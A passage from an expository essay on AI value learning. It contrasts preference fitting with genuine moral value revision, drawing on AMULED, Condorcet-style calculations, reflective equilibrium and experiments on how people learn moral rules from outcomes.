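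The researchers compared AMULED with a hand-designed reward and with feedback labelled "human", which in fact came from a program that followed ethical rules they had set. In the milk task, AMULED did better than this synthetic feedback, but the hand-designed reward worked best. In the driving task, AMULED rescued more women than the agent trained on synthetic feedback, which rescued about 10 on average. The hand-designed reward led to the most rescues, but also to many more collisions and lane changes. Both kinds of feedback caused more collisions than training for the main task alone.

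The language model's mistakes were partly spatial. GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then moved the robot right because this led towards the milk, although moving up would have brought it just as close. Results also depended on the language model and the method of combining beliefs.

These tests measure success by goals that the researchers chose, such as leaving sleeping babies alone. They can show that the feedback steers an agent towards those goals, but not that the feedback represents the five outlooks faithfully or that people would approve of the result. For example, the description of the consequentialist outlook includes both classical utilitarianism and ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, and leaves the language model to reconcile them.

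Without human data, the method also cannot estimate how many people hold each outlook, how stable their judgments are, or when they would refuse to choose. Dubey and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero to minimize variation in its responses. This avoids the instability in the kidney studies, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models often departed from the majority's choice on the questions that divided people.

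Dubey and colleagues recommend the method for routine, low-stakes tasks where detailed human feedback is unavailable. They propose having users and ethicists evaluate its decisions and eventually replacing the language model's feedback with judgments from several people.

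## Value revision or preference fitting

Judgments from several people would tell an agent more about what those people think is right. To conclude what *is* right, the agent also needs a premise connecting people's judgments to what is right. Without that premise, the agent is doing preference fitting, which only adjusts parameters until a model predicts people's choices better. If the agent has such a premise, the same data could support value revision, in which it changes what it treats as right because of something it thinks bears on what is right.

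### The missing premise

In the promise dilemma, with β at 1, a person who follows U breaks the promise with probability 0.881. This figure is the same whether U is true or false. An observer who wants the probability that U is true must also say how likely people are to follow the true theory. Call this probability c, and assume it is the same whether the true theory is U or D. If p is the probability that the person follows U, calculated from her choices with equal starting credences, then

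P(U is true | choices) = c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

One choice of A (breaking the promise) gives p = 0.766. If she follows U, p approaches 1 as the observer sees more of her choices.

| Chance that she follows the true theory (c) | Credence that U is true after one choice of A | Credence that U is true after unlimited choices by a follower of U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.447 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
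| 0.6 | 0.553 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.713 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 1 |

An engineer who treats the usual posterior as a credence that U is true is using the bottom row, and so assuming that the person's moral theory is infallible. If c is 0.6, observing one person indefinitely raises the credence to at most 0.6, because her later choices only confirm which theory she follows.

The choices alone cannot supply c. A record of behaviour shows who received help and who broke a promise, but not which acts were right. People face the same difficulty. *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* (2019) repeats an observation made by philosophers since Hume, that there is "no image of virtue, no taste of goodness, and no smell of evil". It asks how anyone learns a moral theory from perception that contains no explicitly moral information.

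### The case that the update is only fitting

One response is that learning from choices only ever fits preferences. If an engineer applied Bayesian IRL to the behaviour of slaveholders, the calculation would run as it does for anyone else and assign a high credence to a theory that permits slavery, because no step takes the wrongness of slavery into account.

*Learning Machine Morality* (2023) places methods for building morality into machines on a continuum from fully hard-coded to fully learned. Popular techniques for learning implicit preferences from behaviour, including those used to fine-tune language models, are at the learned end, where nobody has to state a moral principle. A system trained this way can reproduce people's verdicts without containing any reasons for them. The paper favours hybrid designs, partly because they are easier to interpret and control.

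The slaveholder example shows that the arithmetic contains no moral premise. The arithmetic also leaves open how an agent uses the result, so the same posterior of 0.766 can have different roles. An assistant whose fixed aim is to act by one user's theory has learned a fact about her, and only its plans change. In an agent built on the framework of Ecoffet and Lehman, an engineer could enter 0.766 as the agent's own credence in U. The agent would then behave as if its values had changed, but typing the number by mistake would have had the same effect. An agent of a third design would first estimate how reliable the person's moral views are, set c at 0.6, and move its credence in U to 0.553.

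It is fair to say that the assistant and the agent with the typed-in credence merely fit preferences. The design that uses c is at least an attempt at moral learning, and its success depends on whether people's judgments are as reliable as it assumes.

### Human judgments as evidence

There is some reason to think people do better than chance at moral judgment, because they practise it all their lives, hear objections from others, and see what their decisions lead to. If many people judge independently and each does even slightly better than chance, the majority is more likely to be right than a single person, as Condorcet showed for juries in 1785.

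Suppose that 101 people each judge whether breaking the promise is right. If U is true it is right, and if D is true it is wrong. Each person has a 60% chance of judging correctly, independently of the others. The probability that a majority is correct is

Σₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ (101 choose k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

With 11 people it would be 0.75, and with one person 0.60.

The same assumptions imply that a vote share is a poor measure of credence. Each judgment in favour of breaking the promise multiplies the odds for U by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each judgment against divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the margin. A vote of 61 to 40 gives odds of 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1, and a credence in U of 0.9998. A vote of 6 to 4 gives odds of 2.25 to 1 and a credence of 0.69. The majority's share is about 60% in both cases, so an engineer who enters it as a credence of 0.6 gets the wrong number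 both times, even if human judgments are evidence of moral truth.

The figure of 0.9998 also assumes that the observer knows how reliable people are. Another observer might give a probability of 0.9 to people being right 60% of the time and 0.1 to people being right 40% of the time. After the vote of 61 to 40, that observer's credence in U should be only 0.90. A million more judgments in the same proportion would not raise it above 0.9, because the data fit U with reliable judges as well as they fit D with unreliable ones. An observer who finds the two levels of reliability equally likely learns nothing about U from the vote.

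If people are right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and the majority in a larger group is right even less often. This is a realistic worry for some questions. Majorities in many past societies accepted slavery, and asking more of their members would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

Shared bias does similar damage, even when the average person is as reliable as before. Suppose that in a third of dilemmas, a common interest or some other shared influence reduces each person's chance of being right to 40%. In the rest, each person is right 70% of the time, so the average is still 60%. The majority of 101 people is then right in only 67% of dilemmas, and adding more people lowers this slightly, towards two thirds. The Dutch commuters might share such a bias, since their own taxes were at stake.

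Nobody has a way to check moral verdicts against later evidence, as courts can sometimes do with a DNA test. The stability of people's answers is a weak substitute. If there is a right answer about which of two patients should get a kidney, someone who chooses the same patient 86% of the time is right either 86% or 14% of the time, and we can't tell which from her consistency.

Agreement on easy cases doesn't help much either. People may be very reliable in judging that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, but U and D both imply that it is. A designer can defend a value of c above one half for the less familiar cases where the theories differ, but only with arguments about where moral judgments come from.

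### Fair representation

A designer can avoid all these difficulties by making no claim to moral truth. Perhaps a system that acts for many people should give each of them a fair say, whether or not their views are correct. A class share of 0.6 is then the quantity the designer wants, and errors in estimating it are ordinary measurement and sampling errors.

This approach still depends on the moral premise that the people a system affects are entitled to influence over it, and no survey can establish that premise. If most respondents thought that only landowners' opinions should count, a designer committed to equal representation would have to overrule them on that question. The approach also removes the original reason for maximising expected choiceworthiness, which was to act sensibly when any of the theories might be true. A vote or a negotiated compromise could represent the public just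 as well as a weighted sum.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating aggregated preferences as the target at all. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is not the most basic fact about what someone cares about. Expected utility theory describes how to satisfy preferences but not which ones are acceptable. People also form some preferences by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and a system that satisfied those preferences could leave them worse off.

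Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume it knows the user's values for certain, and would leave the choice to her when neither option is clearly better. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and it might refuse to harm other people for her.

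On this account, comparisons are data about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the annotators who train language models usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which response they want for themselves. A developer should therefore treat disagreement over these judgments differently from a difference in taste, such as 40% of annotators preferring short answers, which needs no correction. If 40% call a misleading answer truthful, they may be wrong, and the developer has a reason to check the facts.

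Negotiation can also produce options that a survey leaves out. In the promise dilemma, people who disagree about U and D might agree that the agent should first ask whoever received the promise to release the agent from it. A respondent who can only choose between breaking and keeping the promise cannot suggest this. But people with little bargaining power may agree to poor terms, and animals and future generations cannot take part.

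Fair representation gives an agent a reason to follow public opinion, but not a reason to think that opinion has improved. If support for U fell from 60% to 40% after a propaganda campaign, a representative agent would shift its weights too, unless its designers had some test for which changes of opinion are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it far from obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. People's values can drift, or change when they deliberately take up a new way of life or have a transformative experience, and in these cases the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones.

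### Reflection and theories with no prior probability

People also revise their values by thinking about them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. A person begins with her considered judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes one or the other, and she continues until they all fit together. Suppose she accepts U but judges that she should keep the graver promise instead of helping two strangers. She might drop the judgment as a mere habit, or she might decide that being able to rely on other people matters in itself and give up U. Either way, she has revised her moral views without observing any new choices.

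Rawls excludes judgments that people make with hesitation, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from a particular answer. Much of the data for learning moral weights would fail this test, including the commuters' answers and the close comparisons that active learning selects.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to combine machine learning with formal theories of this kind of reasoning. One such theory, abstract argumentation, represents which arguments attack which others and uses this to determine which ones an agent can accept together. Suppose one argument is that the agent should break the promise because two strangers need help. A second argument, that the promise is binding, attacks the first. A third, that the person who received the promise has released the agent from it, attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third argument, so the agent accepts it and rejects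 the second. The agent can then accept the argument for helping the strangers.

Without a release from the promise, the arguments about helping and about the promise might attack each other. The agent could then defend accepting either one, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think keeping both possibilities open may be important to avoid dogmatism. They suggest using such calculations to derive consistent sets of judgments from people's initial ones, then training a language model on the results.

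Bayesian conditioning, the rule behind the updates described so far, has no equivalent of this process. It changes credences when the agent observes something new, and it assumes that the agent already knows everything its theories imply. An agent that works out an unwelcome consequence of D has observed nothing new, so conditioning leaves its credence in D unchanged.

Conditioning also cannot introduce a theory. If the prior credence in theory T is zero, then

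C(T | data) = P(data | T) × 0 / P(data) = 0

Suppose an agent starts with credences of 0.5 in U and 0.5 in D. Someone then proposes theory R, on which a promise binds only as long as the person who received it wants it kept. The agent's credence in R stays at zero however well R fits the agent's evidence.

An open-ended hypothesis with a starting credence of 0.1 would leave the agent room for new theories. When it hears of R, it might move 0.05 from this reserve to R. The ratio of U to D stays the same, as it should if hearing about R is no evidence for either of them. Economists call the principle of preserving such ratios reverse Bayesianism. The agent then has to work out how well R accounts for its earlier evidence, so it must have kept that evidence as well as the resulting credences. Conditioning cannot supply the 0.05, which has to reflect how plausible R seems, for example because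 R explains why a release makes such a difference.

Reflection has weaknesses too, since someone with cruel judgments can find principles that fit those judgments perfectly, and two people who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria. The method also has to give considered judgments some initial credibility, so it needs a version of the premise that people do better than chance. It improves on counting votes because it can discount a particular judgment for a reason. Internal alignment, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe it, cannot do this, because it adjusts a learner's principles to fit hatred as readily as love.

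An AI system might try to predict what people would conclude after reflection and act on that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a partial solution, since it would correct for ignorance and hasty thinking. But the system would still be fitting people's preferences, though their considered preferences are a better target than their first answers.

### How people learn from their own decisions

Experience seems to change people's moral views as well. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, ran four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule and simply weighing costs and benefits led to opposite choices. In one, a man frozen by fear or cold blocks the ladder out of a sinking ferry, and the participant must decide whether to push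 him off so that the people below can escape.

After each decision, participants read what happened and rated how good or bad the outcome was. The cost–benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly for half of the participants, and the reverse was true for the rest.

In the first experiment, the share of the cost–benefit group who chose the cost–benefit option rose from 51.8% in their first dilemma to 68.2% in their last. In the group where rules succeeded, it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Although participants were assigned to groups at random, the groups also differed afterwards by 0.56 standard deviations on a separate scale that measures how far people accept harming some individuals for the greater good.

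Maier and colleagues explain this by learning about strategies. In one of their models, a person keeps an estimate of how often each strategy leads to a good outcome. If she starts with no idea and cost–benefit reasoning works three times in a row, her estimate of its success rate rises from 1/2 to 4/5. In another, each strategy has a value Q, which changes in proportion to the surprise:

Q_new = Q_old + α × (moral evaluation of the decision − Q_old)

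Here α is a learning rate. Maier and colleagues compared these models with ones in which people learn only whether to act or hold back. The data supported the models that estimate success rates more than those that use Q values. In the three experiments the team modelled, learning about strategies best explained the behaviour of 86% to 93% of participants when cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 28% to 42% when rules succeeded. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because there is one cost–benefit strategy but many rules, so a person may learn to trust one rule without trusting another.

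The distinction matters because the lessons carried over mainly for people who had learned about strategies. In the final experiment, the effect was still present when these participants answered the attitude scales about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. Effects on real donations were less consistent. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity promoting trials that deliberately infect volunteers to speed up vaccine development and a charity for conventional research. On average, the cost–benefit group gave the first charity £97.70 and the rules group gave it £86.73. In a third experiment with more than twice as many people, the average effect on donations was not statistically significant, although it was clear among those who had learned about strategies.

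Judgments of moral rightness changed less than choices did, and the effect was significant in only some of the experiments. Maier and colleagues suggest that some participants took the question to be about the action itself, whatever its consequences. A system that learns only from choices would record a larger moral change than people's judgments support.

These results can support arguments both for and against treating human judgments as evidence. If people rely more on whatever has worked, their moral views contain information about consequences that an agent may lack. But people with the same history will also make the same mistakes. If 101 people from each group chose independently at the rates in the last dilemma, a majority of the cost–benefit group would almost certainly favour the cost–benefit option, while a majority of the rules group would favour the rule about 88% of the time.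 The two majorities would usually disagree, solely because the researchers had shown the groups different fictional outcomes.

### Whether good outcomes presuppose a standard of good

On the ferry, the good outcome in both groups is essentially that the man dies and the other passengers live, and the bad outcome is that everyone dies. In the cost–benefit group, the good outcome happens because the participant pushes him, while in the rules group it happens because she doesn't, and he later loses his footing and falls. Participants therefore learned which way of deciding leads to a result they already considered better.

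Maier and colleagues acknowledge that relying on participants' own ratings sidesteps the question of what makes an outcome good. They also separate decision strategies from ethical theories. A utilitarian may follow rules because she usually miscalculates consequences, but she is still a utilitarian.

The same issue arises for an agent that gives more weight to whichever theory has led to better outcomes. If the agent scores the promise dilemma by U, following U earns 2 and following D earns 0. If it scores by D, following U earns 0 and following D earns 1. Each theory scores higher by its own standard, so comparing the scores provides no evidence about which theory is true.

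Such an agent can still learn from experience. Suppose it judges outcomes by U, but its attempts to help succeed only 30% of the time, and each broken promise reduces welfare by 1 unit through lost trust. Breaking a promise then changes welfare by 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4 on average, compared with 0 for keeping it. The agent would learn to keep its promises while still valuing only welfare.

Learning from outcomes requires some ability to tell good results from bad ones, but it doesn't require a complete theory in advance. Someone may expect to approve of an outcome but be appalled when she sees it. If she decides that her reaction reveals something her principles had overlooked, she has begun to revise her standard for judging outcomes. This revision depends on both the outcome and her judgment that her reaction is a better guide than her principle.

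In *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026) apply reinforcement learning to the question of whose welfare counts. In their model, a person gives a stranger's welfare more weight if taking it into account led to a better outcome than she expected, and less if the outcome was worse. In a simple version with a learning rate of 0.1, someone starts with a weight of 0.4 on strangers and expects an exchange to be worth 1 to her. The weight rises to 0.5 if the exchange turns out to be worth 2, and falls to 0.2 if she loses 1.

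One model simulates agents in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, and in other environments that reward exploitation. It reproduced patterns in earlier data on how much people in different small-scale societies share with a stranger and how often people in 188 Italian municipalities return lost letters. *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers* (Spiteri, 2026) adds that people in towns where more people worked were more likely to post the letters, whether the addressee had a typical Italian name or a foreign one. The simulations show that learning from exchanges could produce these patterns, but other causes might too.

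This may be how people come to care about strangers, but it has an obvious flaw as a method for deciding whom an agent *should* care about. Spiteri gives the example of a buyer who pays for a bicycle online and never receives it. According to the theory, she then gives less weight to the welfare of strangers like the seller. She has good reason to trust them less, but being cheated is no evidence that their suffering matters less. An agent that learned its moral weights this way would treat people's importance as depending on how profitable they are to deal with.

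According to the abstract of Lieder's talk *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (UC Irvine, 2026), attention determines what people learn from consequences, and attending to how their actions affected distant others changes how people treat those others. If an agent's designers record only the effects on its users, the agent cannot learn from harm to anyone else.

### Telling the two apart in a machine

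A designer could test an agent by giving it an argument and no new choice data. Suppose the agent has learned that promises to friends bind more than promises to strangers, and the designer points out that none of its principles justifies the difference. An agent that only applies Bayes' rule to a fixed list of theories cannot take in the argument, so its weights stay the same. A language model might respond to almost any confident text, so the designer should also try a bad argument for the same conclusion, and check whether any change extends to other cases that the good argument covers.

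PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments that offer a rough human comparison. Participants who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, while those who thought about their intuitions showed no similar increase. The effect on sensitivity to consequences was inconsistent. A machine could reproduce this pattern just by predicting how people react to arguments. A more revealing test would use a fallacy that persuades most people, because a system that fits human preferences should shift its judgments as people do, while an agent that responds to reasons should not.

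Transfer to a new domain is harder to interpret. An agent that has learned a principle about promises from medical cases should be able to apply it to business, but a preference model that uses the same features in both domains can do the same. To distinguish them, the designer needs cases in which people's behaviour departs from the principle. If people keep promises to their neighbours but often break them to foreigners, a fitted model will learn a lower weight for promises to foreigners after a few examples. An agent that holds the principle should look for a morally relevant difference between the two groups and, if it finds none, treat the broken promises as lapses.

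The test cases should also vary which option requires action, as Maier and colleagues did, or the agent could pass by learning not to act. Even people show limited transfer. In *Moral decision making on the fly*, participants applied newly learned moral rules to tasks without feedback, but abandoned a rule when it conflicted with maximising utility. A machine that did the same might be copying people, or it might have concluded that utility matters more than the rule. Asking which further cases would change its answer could help distinguish these explanations.

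Value revision and preference fitting should differ most clearly when the agent learns that its data are biased. Suppose 101 people have voted 61 to 40 for breaking the promise, and an agent that assumes people are right 60% of the time has a credence of 0.9998 in U. It then learns that the wording of the question produced this split, and would have done so whichever theory was true. The vote no longer favours either theory, so the agent's credence in U should return to 0.5. A system that predicts answers to the same question should still predict that 60% will favour breaking the promise, since the wording will influence the next respondents too.

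A system that aims to represent people fairly would also have a reason to discard those answers if a neutral question would have drawn different ones. The designer would need a bias that survives careful questioning, such as an interest the whole population shares, to distinguish this system from an agent that is trying to find out what is right. The designer must then decide what counts as a bias. A follower of D might say that sympathy for the two strangers distorts people's judgment about the promise, while a follower of U would say that sympathy is how people notice what matters.
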